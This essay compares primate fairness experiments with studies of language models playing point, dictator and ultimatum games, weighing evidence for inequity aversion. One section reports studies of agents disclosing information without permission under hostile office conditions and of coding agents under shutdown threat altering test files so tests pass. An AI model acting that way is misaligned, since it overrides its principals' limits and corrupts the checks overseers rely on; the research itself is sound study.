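The model chose three times in each conversation. It made the first choice without knowing the score. It then learned that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and could change its mind. Finally it was told which option its peer had chosen, and could change again. The peer never actually played, because the experimenters made up its moves. Four possible scores and four possible peer choices made 16 cases. Running these with eight models in 56 pairings took 896 conversations for each set of options.

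The models behaved quite differently. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the most destructive, and sometimes gave up points of its own to impose heavy losses on its peer. Grok 3 mini mostly tried to get points for itself. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adapted to the peer's moves. In the constant-gap set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B on every turn, each explaining that both it and its peer would gain.

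It's hard to say how much of this is envy. Pungalia and colleagues cite the Fehr–Schmidt formula, which subtracts alpha from a player's utility for each point it is behind and beta for each point it is ahead. In the constant-gap set, A has a utility of 5 − 2·alpha and B has a utility of 4 − 2·beta, so a player should prefer B if alpha exceeds beta by more than 0.5. But B replaces a two-point deficit with a two-point lead, which is no more equal, so a model playing only to finish ahead would choose it too.

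Adding an equal option, such as four points each, would separate these motives. Under the formula, the equal split would be worth 4 and B would be worth 4 − 2·beta. A model that disliked inequality in both directions would choose the equal split, while one that wanted to win would choose B. None of the three sets has an equal option, although the abstract of *neuralFOMO* describes GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as pulling their peer down to equalise outcomes.

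C and D are easier to interpret, because a player with a beta between 0 and 1 would always be better off with B. In one conversation Qwen3-30B started with A, then switched to C after its peer made an aggressive move, giving up four points. Pungalia and colleagues interpret this as Qwen putting its relative position ahead of its own score. But in the constant-gap set, B would have given Qwen the same two-point lead and three more points than C. Either Qwen wanted to hurt its peer as an end in itself, or it played badly.

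The researchers also interpreted the same choice differently in different models. Mistral Small 3.2 reliably chose B, which they took as a sign of stable prosocial preferences. When Claude and DeepSeek chose B, the researchers suggested that ethical language can mask competitive positioning. GPT-5-mini explained one choice of B by saying that A would leave it worse off than its peer. That is close to the textbook definition of disadvantageous inequity aversion, but the researchers included it among their examples of reasoning without envy.

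The "self-first" score rises as a model gives up more of its own points, but the discussion treats a high score as self-interest. In the constant-gap set, any model that chooses B scores 0.125 because it gives up one of the eight points between the best and worst options. A reported rise in self-interest from one set to another may therefore mean that the models sacrificed more.

A second part of the study described an office in which the other model took the credit, became the boss or earned more for similar work. The researchers told the tested model to be "authentic, not corporate" when rating its own envy from 1 to 5. It also answered questionnaires designed for people. Models gave more hostile answers in abstract comparisons with a rival than in workplace situations. Pungalia and colleagues attribute this to workplace norms and acknowledge that a model may give socially desirable answers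 or describe emotions it does not have.

### Newer tests record more of what agents do

In *Workerville* (October 2026), Luo, Mao and colleagues tested six leading models on 210 office tasks under 16 sets of conditions. They varied the supervisor's behaviour, the advice of peers and the contents of the agent's long-term memory, which in some versions included resentment and suspicion. Agents disclosed information without permission in 16.5 per cent of cases when none of these three influences was negative, 60.1 per cent when two were, and 50.3 per cent when all three were.

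This is stronger evidence than a survey that an agent's working environment can change its conduct. It is weaker evidence of resentment, because the harsh supervisor also asked the agent to skip checks or release restricted material, and an agent that simply obeyed would have produced the same result. Some of the negative memories also contained examples of agents acting first and asking later, which the agent could have copied. The experiment did not vary pay.

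*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a test of coding agents under pressure, such as a message that their previous three attempts had failed or a threat to shut down and replace agents that fail. It warns developers not to rely on interviews to predict what a model will do as an agent. Not every model showed a gap between what it said and what it did. Two Claude models openly reported the conflict in their tasks in 238 of 240 episodes. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 44 model versions. That experiment includes a shutdown threat much like Worker C's, but it measures what the agent does, such as whether it changes a test file so that all the tests pass.

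Pay varies in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), in which agents play a game that has managers. When managers got a salary of five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents began making private deals, which they had not done before. Qwen agents went from 12 to 26 deals per 100 agent-rounds. Deals became rarer when being a manager cost money. The salary seems to have worked as an incentive, which is different from causing resentment among agents that didn't get it.

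In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents paid tasks that they needed one another's information to finish. In one version, the agents couldn't see how the others were doing. This helped some weaker models, perhaps because they stopped treating the task as a contest, but sometimes deprived stronger ones of useful information about the group's progress. Hiding peers' success is a bit like putting a screen between two monkeys, but it can't show whether an agent objects to a peer's earnings, because it hides other information too.

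### How close these tests come to the capuchin experiment

| | Capuchins, 2003 | Hall, Imas and Nguyen | Pungalia and colleagues, point game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Food | Credits | Points |
| Can the subject refuse its reward? | Yes | No | No, but it can choose fewer points |
| What researchers record | Whether it exchanges the token and takes the food | Opinions and writing | Choices |
| Can it reduce the partner's reward? | No | No | Yes |
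| Better reward in view that goes to nobody? | Yes | No | No |

The differences in the first two rows are serious. Before the main test, the capuchins had shown that they preferred grapes, and they gave up food when they refused. Worker C had no comparable chance to show that it wanted credits. It learned about its pay after finishing the work, so it could neither stop working nor turn the pay down. In the point game, a model does lose points when it holds back its peer, but it is also told who is ahead, which invites it to compete.

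The control in the last row matters most for interpretation, because without it a researcher cannot tell inequity aversion from disappointment. If unequal pay had changed Worker C's answers, the experiment could not have shown whether the agent minded its colleague's higher pay or was reacting to the mention of a larger sum it might have earned.

### A test with three conditions

A closer copy of the monkey experiment could work as follows. Two agents sort batches of documents for 25 rounds. After each round, the program running the test offers the first agent one credit, which it can accept or refuse. The credits buy extra searches for a later task, so that they are at least useful to the agent, though whether it cares about them is another matter. Only the rest of the message changes:

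- **Both low:** the partner also gets one credit.
- **Partner high:** the partner gets three credits for the same work.
- **Shown to no one:** the partner gets one credit, and the message says that a three-credit reward was available but went to nobody.

An agent that refuses loses its own credit without affecting its partner's, as in the capuchin test. This loss matters because, according to *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), much of the favouritism that agents seem to show towards their own group comes from tasks in which they lose nothing by showing it.

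The refusal rates in this table are invented, to show how a researcher might read different results.

| Both low | Partner high | Shown to no one | What the pattern would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 6% | Inequity aversion |
| 5% | 30% | 29% | Disappointment |
| 5% | 30% | 18% | Some of each |
| 5% | 15% | 30% | Disappointment, with the partner's reward making refusal less likely |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | Neither; the agent may never refuse anything |

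In each of the top three rows, refusals rise from 5 per cent in the first condition to 30 per cent in the second. A researcher who left out "Shown to no one" might conclude from this rise that AI agents resent unequal pay. The useful comparison is between "Partner high" and "Shown to no one", because three credits appear in both and only the recipient differs.

Measuring such differences would not take many runs. Suppose each condition had 200 independent sessions and the researcher counted only the last-round decision from each. If the rates were 30 and 18 per cent, the difference would be 12 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 20. But those sessions would test only one model and one wording. The phrase "went to nobody" might affect a model's decisions because it suggests waste or something suspicious, rather than because of unfairness. The researcher should therefore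 write several dozen versions of the task and check that the pattern holds across them, which matters more than repeating one version thousands of times.

Refusal may also be too unusual for an assistant trained to finish the job, which would produce zero refusals in every condition. The researcher could check for this by including a few offers that any sensible agent should turn down, such as a payment that costs more to collect than it is worth. If the agent accepts those too, its acceptance of unequal pay is not evidence about fairness. The researcher could also let the agent choose how many optional rounds to work, since it might do fewer without ever refusing outright.

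A further change would separate disappointment with the manager from disappointment with the pay. A manager would decide who gets what in half the sessions, and a fixed rule would decide in the other half, much as the machine replaced the person in the chimpanzee experiment. If the agent refused in "Shown to no one" only when a manager decided, it would seem to be objecting to how someone had treated it.

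Even the pattern in the top row would not quite be inequity aversion in the economists' sense, because an agent that refuses one credit while its partner keeps three widens the gap. The researcher could add a version in which refusing also cancels the partner's credits. In that version, as in the capuchins' button-pressing test, an agent should refuse only if its alpha is above 0.5. An agent that refused in the original version but not in this one would be harder to explain, because it would give up its credit only when that left its partner ahead.

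## Chimpanzees and language models dividing a reward

When a capuchin refuses cucumber, its neighbour still keeps the grape, so the capuchin ends up further behind. In the ultimatum game, refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing, so a player who dislikes being behind can close the gap by giving up its own reward. Economists have played this game with people since the 1980s, and researchers have adapted it for chimpanzees and, more recently, for language models. The chimpanzees mostly accepted whatever they were offered. The models mostly offer about half, but changing the story or the model's role can lower the same model's offer to nothing or raise it well above half.

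### What the formula predicts

Suppose the proposer keeps 8 out of 10 and offers 2. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, in which alpha penalises being behind and beta penalises being ahead, the responder's options are worth:

- Accept: 2 − alpha × (8 − 2) = 2 − 6·alpha
- Refuse: 0

Refusing an offer of 2 out of 10 is better if alpha is above 1/3. For an offer of 1, alpha only has to be above 1/8, and for an offer of 4, it has to be above 2. An offer of half leaves no gap, so no responder should refuse it.

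In the dictator game nobody can refuse. A dictator who gives away x out of 10, up to half, has a utility of:

(10 − x) − beta × (10 − 2x) = 10 − 10·beta + (2·beta − 1)·x

Each dollar given away costs the dictator one dollar but narrows the gap by two. A dictator with a beta above 1/2 therefore gives until the shares are equal, while one with a beta below 1/2 keeps everything. The formula never predicts a gift of more than half, because each dollar beyond that point costs the dictator a dollar and also puts the dictator two dollars further behind.

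People's choices vary more than this. Engel's 2011 review of human dictator games found an average gift of about 28 per cent. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) notes that about 36 per cent of people gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything. The rest gave other amounts, which fit the formula only as noise.

The formula also implies that multiplying all the payoffs by a thousand doesn't change which share is best, so a player should offer the same percentage of $10 and of $10,000. A player with a beta above 1/2 should offer half in both the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, and the ultimatum game, where they can. A selfish player gives nothing in the dictator game but may offer nearly half in the ultimatum game for fear of being refused, so a generous offer in the ultimatum game is weak evidence that a player likes equality.

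### Chimpanzees and raisins

Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, tested 11 chimpanzees in Leipzig. A proposer and a responder sat in adjacent cages, facing two sliding trays. Each tray held a dish of raisins for each of them. The proposer chose a tray by pulling it halfway in, which was as far as the proposer could move it. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way so that both could eat. If the responder did nothing for a minute, the experimenter took all the food away.

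One tray always gave the proposer eight raisins and the responder two. The other tray varied, which made four different games.

| The other tray (proposer/responder) | Proposers chose 8/2 | Responders refused 8/2 | Responders refused the other tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% | 0% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 100% | 11% | – |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% | 44% |

People who play these four games refuse 8/2 most often when the proposer could have chosen 5/5, and hardly ever when the alternative was 10/0. The payoffs from 8/2 are the same each time, so people must also care about what the proposer could have done instead, which the formula doesn't include. The chimpanzees' refusal rates did not differ reliably between the games, and the slight differences were in the opposite direction.

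Jensen and his co-authors concluded that chimpanzees do not share the human sensitivity to fairness. In terms of the formula, the results are a little less definite. A responder that accepts two raisins might still have an alpha of up to 1/3, and a proposer that prefers 8/2 to 5/5 might still have a beta of up to 1/2. Offers of zero are a more sensitive test, because the responder loses nothing by refusing and even a slight dislike of being behind should make it refuse. The responders refused only 44 per cent of these offers. However, chimpanzees find it hard not to pull. In a separate check, when pulling a rod brought them no food, they held back only about 64 per cent of the time. Some of the accepted zero offers were probably failures of self-control, but there is no sign that the proposer's ten raisins gave the responder an extra reason to refuse.

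The chimpanzees didn't seem upset either. Displays and tantrums occurred in less than 2 per cent of trials, all from one animal in one session. In another experiment, these same chimpanzees reacted that way 40 per cent of the time when their food was taken away.

Jensen and colleagues also checked that the animals could see what a partner would get. A chimpanzee on its own had to look into the far dishes, choose a tray, and then walk round to the partner's cage to eat. It chose the better tray more often than chance. The timing of the game is a bigger problem because, according to Live Science, accepting an offer started the next round at once, while refusing meant a minute's wait. An impatient chimpanzee might have accepted two raisins to avoid the wait. If so, it stood to lose more than the two raisins by refusing, and the upper limit on alpha is higher than 1/3.

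### Chimpanzees and tokens

Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game*, tried to make the task simpler and more like the human one. The team included Frans de Waal and Sarah Brosnan, who ran the cucumber experiment. The science journalist Ed Yong describes the design in *Do chimpanzees care about fairness?* (2013). Six bananas lay in view, and an experimenter held out two tokens. One token stood for an equal split, and the other for five bananas to the proposer and one to the responder. The proposer took a token and passed it to the responder, which could accept by handing it back to the experimenter or refuse by dropping it.

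Three pairs of chimpanzees played, and one pair swapped roles, so there were four proposers. All four chose the equal token more often in this game than in a simpler test in which the partner had no say. Children aged two to seven changed their choices in the same way. Proctor's group took this as evidence that the human sense of fairness has a long evolutionary history.

No chimpanzee refused an offer. Joseph Henrich and the anthropologist Joan Silk objected in a letter, *Interpretative problems with chimpanzee ultimatum game* (2013), that the experimenters had never trained the animals to understand that they could refuse. If none of the chimpanzees understood this, the proposers had no reason to fear a refusal. Henrich and Silk suggest that the proposers were confused. When they gave the token straight to the experimenter, they consistently picked the one that gave them the larger reward.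 When they had to give it to another chimpanzee first, they may have lost track of what determined their reward, or been reluctant to part with the more valuable token. If a proposer that almost never chose the equal token starts picking at random, it will choose that token half the time, which looks like a large increase in fairness. In two of the three pairs, the choices were indistinguishable from random, so the case for fairness depends on one pair.

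Proctor told Yong that the lack of refusals made the result more striking, because the proposers became fairer without ever having an offer refused. De Waal argued on Emory University's *Chimpanzees' Response to (Un)Fairness* that fairness is measured in the proposer, not the responder, and that the chimpanzees had shown dissatisfaction with selfish offers. Jensen thinks the responder's reaction is the whole point of the game, because the threat of refusal makes proposers act fairly.

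Jensen's side has the better argument, and would still have it if the same results had come from sixty chimpanzees. Proposers shared more when they needed their partner's cooperation and took more when they did not, as a selfish but careful bargainer would. A chimpanzee that liked equality would have chosen the equal token in both tests.

Later experiments found that chimpanzees bargain quite well. *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021) gave some responders an alternative to fall back on. Both species used it to reject unequal offers, and proposers tended to make fairer ones. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), chimpanzees raised their offers over time when two proposers competed for one responder. These results don't require an aversion to inequality,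 since a responder with an alternative loses less by refusing. But they do suggest that the apes in the raisin experiment were able to refuse bad offers and accepted them because they had no better alternative.

The human pattern also varies across societies and age groups, and describing behavior as "like humans" often means it is like that of undergraduates. Henrich and Silk point out that people in the smallest-scale societies often make low offers and rarely refuse them, and that older adults in Western countries offer about the same amount in the dictator and ultimatum games.

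### Language models as dictators

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten downloadable models in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. In their version of the dictator game, player B can reject player A's offer, but A then keeps the whole sum, so a selfish player A should offer nothing. For comparison, they ran a "pie game", in which A makes two shares and B picks one. Here a selfish player A should divide the sum equally, and all eight models tested divided it roughly equally. The models could therefore work out an even split when fairness and self-interest both called for one.

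In the dictator game, offers differed between language models, and some models' offers also changed with how the game was described. The researchers described the same game in three ways. The model either advised player A, played player A in a story about two players, or divided the money directly with the user. The table gives the approximate offers that the researchers' statistical model implies when the language model answers without giving an explanation.

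| Model | Advising A | Playing A in a story | Dividing money with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

OLMo 2 and Phi 4 behave roughly like a player with a beta above 1/2, and Gemma 3 like one with a beta below 1/2. The size of the sum didn't meaningfully change how any of them behaved, which also fits the formula. The Mistral Small models and Llama 4 Scout fit the formula less well, because their offers depend on whose decision it is.

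The models' explanations give another reason to doubt that larger offers show generosity. Phi 4 justified one offer of 40 per cent by noting that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That reasoning suits the ultimatum game, but in the game Phi 4 was playing, a rejection would have left it with everything. Gemma 3 made the same mistake but offered almost nothing, betting that its partner would prefer something to nothing. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but Phi 4's offer, at least, looks more like a misapplied ultimatum-game strategy than generosity.

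### Are the models more averse to inequality than people?

Cook and his co-authors fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the offers of nine models. They left out Gemma 3, whose offers never varied. They use "alpha" for the penalty for having more, which Fehr and Schmidt call beta, and they report logarithms. Converted to Fehr and Schmidt's terms, beta is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Alpha, the penalty for having less, is between 1.1 and 3.3. Cook and his co-authors cite a review that puts the two penalties at about 0.4 and 0.5 for people, and conclude that almost all of the models are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

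A beta of 1.5 is strange if taken literally, because a player with a beta above 1 would throw away their own money just to reduce their lead over the other player. These models never had the chance to do that. In the dictator game, every beta above 1/2 predicts giving half, so something other than the gifts must determine the exact size of the estimate.

Real offers scatter around the best one, so the statistical model includes a third parameter, lambda, for how much they scatter. The pattern of offers then depends on how fast utility falls on either side of an equal split, relative to lambda. This ratio is (2·beta − 1)/lambda below half and (1 + 2·alpha)/lambda above half. The offers therefore determine only these two ratios, not alpha, beta and lambda separately. For example, Phi 4's estimates are a beta of 1.48, an alpha of 1.82 and a lambda of 0.31, but a beta of 0.99, an alpha of 0.66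 and half the lambda would predict exactly the same offers.

So the offers support the claim that beta is above 1/2 for most of these models, but not that it is three times the human value or any other particular multiple. Most of these models still differ from people, whose gifts average well below half.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, an older and smaller Google model, play both roles in the ultimatum game for sums from 2 to 10. They estimated a beta of 0.54, just above the threshold for an equal split, and an alpha of 0.45. In humans, alpha is usually larger than beta.

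Neither estimate is very reliable. The researchers based beta on the average offer, but a selfish proposer in the ultimatum game might also offer nearly half. An alpha of 0.45 also doesn't match the model's behaviour. A responder with that alpha should refuse 2 out of 10, since 2 − 6 × 0.45 is −0.7, yet the researchers report that Gemma accepted any positive offer. A responder that accepts 1 out of 10 has an alpha of at most 1/8. The small sums may partly explain the mismatch, because accepting 1 out of 3 is compatible with any alpha up to 1. Either way, Gemma made generous offers and accepted small ones, which could come from a dislike of being ahead or from caring little about its own payoff.

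### The same payoffs in a different story

A second experiment by Cook and colleagues kept the payoffs of the dictator game but changed the story. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer to sell it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader gets the full market value. Offering a 50 per cent discount is therefore the same as giving away half the money. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero, and other models also kept more, though by different amounts. The models gave less when the other party was more anonymous and the task looked less like sharing out a sum.

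The researchers think this works partly because the new story steers the models away from published research on such games. A more charitable explanation is that fairness depends on the situation. A person who would split found money with a stranger would not give a bank $50,000, and that doesn't make their sense of fairness unstable. People also give less as social distance increases. The result does rule out a preference over payoffs alone, which is what the formula describes. If these models have a preference for equality, it applies only in situations that look like sharing.

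Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave eight models ten neutral wordings of the dictator game and ran each wording ten times. They also varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Most of the models' offers centred on half. When the models departed from an even split, they usually gave away more than half, except for Qwen 2.5, which was more inclined to keep money for itself.

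Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little. Longer ones, which AI companies had written for their own chatbots, sometimes changed a lot. The prompts for DeepSeek and Grok each made several models markedly more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Claude's prompt had no large effect on any model. Two products built on the same model might therefore divide money differently because of instructions unrelated to dividing money.

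Gemini also gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", and a preference about fairness probably wouldn't depend on an abbreviation. It gave a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to half when the wording, the sum or the unit changed. They are the best candidates here for a stable preference, although a fixed habit of answering "half" would produce the same data.

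### Giving the model a character

Researchers have also kept the game the same and given the model a persona. Cook and colleagues used 60 invented Americans, each with an age, a job, a home town and a short biography. Differences between personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 per cent in any of the six other models. The persona changed Mistral Small 3.1's reasons more than its offer. Playing an accountant called Kathleen, it offered 45 per cent and explained this in terms of professional balance.

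Ma tested whether personas shift a model's giving in the same direction as the corresponding traits do in people. The experiment gave GPT-4o and a range of downloadable models random combinations of traits such as age, sex, income, education and personality type. It also varied whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards. Of 14 factors with a known effect in people, Llama 3.1-405B matched the human direction on ten and GPT-4o on two. Bigger models were not reliably more human-like. Most models did give more to a stranger they would later meet than to one they would not, as people do.

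GPT-4o's poor score doesn't show that it lacks a preference for equality, because someone committed to equal shares would give the same amount whatever their income or personality type. Failing to imitate human variation could even be evidence of such a preference. The spread of gifts is more informative. For most of Ma's models, gifts clustered at nothing and half, with little in between. Ma rightly sees this as a failure to capture the nuance of human choices, but it is also what the formula predicts for a player whose beta is sometimes below 1/2 and sometimes above it. The models seem to switch between two rules, "keep it" and "split it", depending on the prompt.

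### Offers above half

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found models that went well past half. They had six models play both sides of the ultimatum game, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The proposer was either the model or a person it was advising, and the responder was either a person or another AI. The last column below is the alpha that would make a responder indifferent at the model's average minimum. It is only a rough guide, because the averages combine different conditions.

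| Model | Average share offered | Smallest share it would accept | Matching alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns. In "Spock mode", both players calculate selfishly, so the proposer offers next to nothing and the responder accepts it. In "human mode", the proposer offers roughly half and the responder sometimes refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", the proposer gives away considerably more than half. The same model can show more than one pattern, depending on the sum and the players.

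Only GPT-5 mini is consistent across both roles, putting money first in each. Mistral is the clearest case against a single underlying preference. As a responder it accepts only offers of nearly half or more, which suggests a strong aversion to getting less than the other player. Yet as a proposer it keeps only 38 per cent and gives away 62. A player with an alpha of 7.1 would value keeping 38 out of 100 at 38 − 7.1 × 24, or about −132, and an equal split at 50.

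The models' explanations suggest that they were mainly trying to avoid having their offers refused. Mistral once advised a person to keep $1 out of $10 and offer an AI $9, to be sure of getting something. That is an odd idea of fairness and also a poor strategy, since an offer of half is already very safe. When Llama 3.3 played for itself against another AI, it gave up 96 per cent of what it could have earned. This estimate assumes that the other AI would accept the same minimum offer as Llama.

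Each tenfold increase in the sum also lowered the share offered by about 13 percentage points for Llama 3.2, 9 for Llama 3.3 and 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral, but raised it by 6 for Gemma and left it unchanged for GPT-5 mini. Under the formula, the sum should not affect the share, although people break this rule as well. The responder's identity changed the share by up to 27 points, but the direction varied by model. DeepSeek offered people much more than it offered AIs, while Gemma offered people much less.

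The effect was largest for Llama 3.3, which offered about 92 per cent when playing for itself against an AI for $10, but recommended offering about 20 per cent when advising a person in the same position. Llama 4 Scout and the Mistral Small models showed a similar gap between playing and advising in the Federal Reserve experiment. One explanation is that these models give weight to a user's money but not to their own. A model that has no use for money loses nothing by giving it away, just as a chimpanzee loses nothing by giving away objects it doesn't want, and has no particular reason to stop at half. If so, a generous offer in these games may show how little weight the model gives its own payoff, rather than how much it gives equality.

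### Adding the threat of refusal

Proctor's group compared chimpanzees' choices when a partner could refuse and when the partner could not. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made the same comparison with ten language models, using the wording of an experiment in Indian villages. The sums ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and each model answered 150 times in every condition.

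GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 usually gave more in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse, than in the dictator game, where the other player could not. DeepSeek-R1 was the most strategic. It almost always gave nothing in the dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, although it often offered more after estimating the least the other player would accept. The other five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game.

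A player with a stable preference for equality would offer half in both games, and a selfish one would offer more when the other player can reject the offer. Giving more to the powerless player fits neither preference. Polachek and his co-authors interpret it as a failure to tell the two games apart, but that would produce equal offers. The pattern could come from compassion for a player who has no say, or from the instructions, which use "responder" in one game and "receiver" in the other. Gemini also responded differently to "BTC" and "Bitcoin".

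In some conditions, the prompt also told the model that it already had 493 rupees. A proposer that wanted everyone to end up with the same amount would have more reason to share if it counted that money. Nine of the ten models offered less when told about the money, though for some the effect was very small. The villagers' offers had not depended significantly on what they already had.

### Changing what happens inside the model

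All of these experiments infer a preference from choices. Two groups have also looked for a mechanism, by altering the models' internal activity.

Cook and colleagues used control vectors to steer models' offers. They ran a model on pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". The difference in internal activity between the two prompts gives a vector, and adding some of it to the model's activity during the game pushes the model towards optimizing or towards fairness. The pairs all came from the currency-trading story, but the vector also worked in the ordinary dictator game, where it moved offers towards nothing or towards half. With a strong enough push, even Gemma 3 moved towards equal offers.

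Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. It gave 46 per cent of the money by default, 49 per cent when told to be generous and 22 per cent when told to be selfish. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many "features", some with a recognisable meaning, and picked out the 2,048 that differed most between the generous and selfish versions. Some of these features promoted words such as "split" and "equal", and others promoted "zero" and "minimal".

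To find out which features mattered, they kept the generous prompt but replaced some features' values with those from the selfish version. Replacing about 330 features that are more active in tasks needing step-by-step reasoning cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing a similar number of features linked to quick, associative judgments cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining features cut it by 0.6 points.

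They also combined the features into a single direction and tested it in games they had not used to find it. Pushing the model towards generosity raised its offers in the ultimatum game. In an investment game, the same push raised the share of money the model entrusted to a partner from 16 to 43 per cent, while the opposite push cut it to 3 per cent. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the push was not simply making every number bigger.

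When the model was the responder, the same push raised the smallest offer it would accept. This makes sense if the direction represents something closer to "shares should be equal" than to pure generosity. Pure generosity should have lowered the minimum, because refusing an offer hurts the proposer. The result is the best evidence so far for a fairness-like mechanism in a language model that affects both what it gives and what it accepts.

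It is less clear whether the mechanism is a preference of the model's own. The researchers found the features by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so these may be the features it uses to play a generous character. Zhang and colleagues can strengthen or weaken them in a model that otherwise gives about half. Cook's group can do the same in Gemma 3, which otherwise gives nothing, so a model can evidently have a working representation of fairness and still keep all the money.

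## Tokens as pay and as gifts

Giving something away is a sacrifice only if the giver wanted it. This is easy to check when the gift is food. But many primate experiments use tokens, such as metal discs or coloured cylinders, which are worth only what an experimenter will exchange for them, so researchers have had to find ways to tell whether an animal values them. The same problem is harder to solve with a language model that is offered points, dollars or credits.

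### Monkeys with a budget

An animal learns what a token is worth by trading it. In *Competing demands of prosociality and equity in monkeys*, Brosnan, Houser and colleagues (2010) taught ten capuchins to trade a metal bolt for a piece of cucumber and a large washer for a grape. They dropped five of each token into the chamber, let the monkey return them in any order and gave it the matching food for each one. Each monkey made 50 exchanges on each of two days.

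A capuchin can learn to trade a token for food without using the token as money. In the cucumber experiment, a capuchin had one rock and could only exchange it for what the experimenter was offering, so the exchange was more like a job than a purchase. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) gave each capuchin a budget of 12 identical aluminium discs per session and a choice of two experimenters to trade with. The experimenters stood on opposite sides of the monkey's chamber, each with a dish of food in one hand and the other hand held out empty. The monkey put a disc in an empty hand and got the food from that person's dish. The experimenters swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey that always used the same side would divide its discs equally between them.

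For each of three monkeys, the researchers found two foods that it would reliably buy some of: apple, and either grapes or gelatin cubes. They then halved the price of apple by giving two pieces per disc. A lower price also makes a buyer richer, so they cut the budget to compensate. One monkey, NN, had been buying about five pieces of apple and seven grapes. These would now cost 2.5 + 7 = 9.5 discs, and NN's new budget was 10. It could eat almost exactly as before, so a large shift towards apple would be a response to the price.

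| Monkey | Discs, before and after | Share spent on apple | Pieces of apple bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| FL | 12, then 10 | 47%, then 69% | 5.6, then 13.8 |
| NN | 12, then 10 | 42%, then 64% | 5.0, then 12.8 |
| AG | 12, then 9 | 51%, then 50% | 6.1, then 9.0 |

All three monkeys bought more apple, as economic theory predicts for a consistent buyer. But AG kept spending half its discs on apple and got more only because each disc bought more. A monkey that ignored prices and always traded on the same side would have done the same. AG's result also fits some consistent preferences, but AG later became unresponsive and left the study. The good evidence that capuchins understand prices therefore comes from two animals, although both changed their spending a lot.

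Five monkeys then chose which of two people to trade with for apple. In 87 per cent of trades, they chose a person who gave one or two pieces at random over a person who always gave one. When both people always gave one piece, but one of them first displayed two and took one away, the monkeys chose the other person 79 per cent of the time. Each monkey was tested alone, so none of them could have been reacting to a neighbour who got more. Capuchins evidently avoid people who show more than they give, which supports the explanation that the monkeys who refused cucumber did so out of disappointment.

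Animals don't need great intelligence to spend sensibly. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rats and pigeons had a limited number of lever presses to divide among different rewards, and mostly made consistent choices when the amount of reward per press changed.

### One for me, or one for each of us

In the prosocial choice test, the chooser gets one piece of food either way and decides whether a partner gets one too. Researchers write the two options as 1/0 (food for the chooser only) and 1/1 (one piece each).

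Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005), in *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, ran the test with 18 chimpanzees at two sites, in Louisiana and Texas. The chimpanzees first learned alone how to bring food within reach by pulling a rope, a handle or a hose. They then chose between 1/0, which delivered food only to them, and 1/1, which also delivered food to the other enclosure. That enclosure sometimes held a familiar group member and was sometimes empty.

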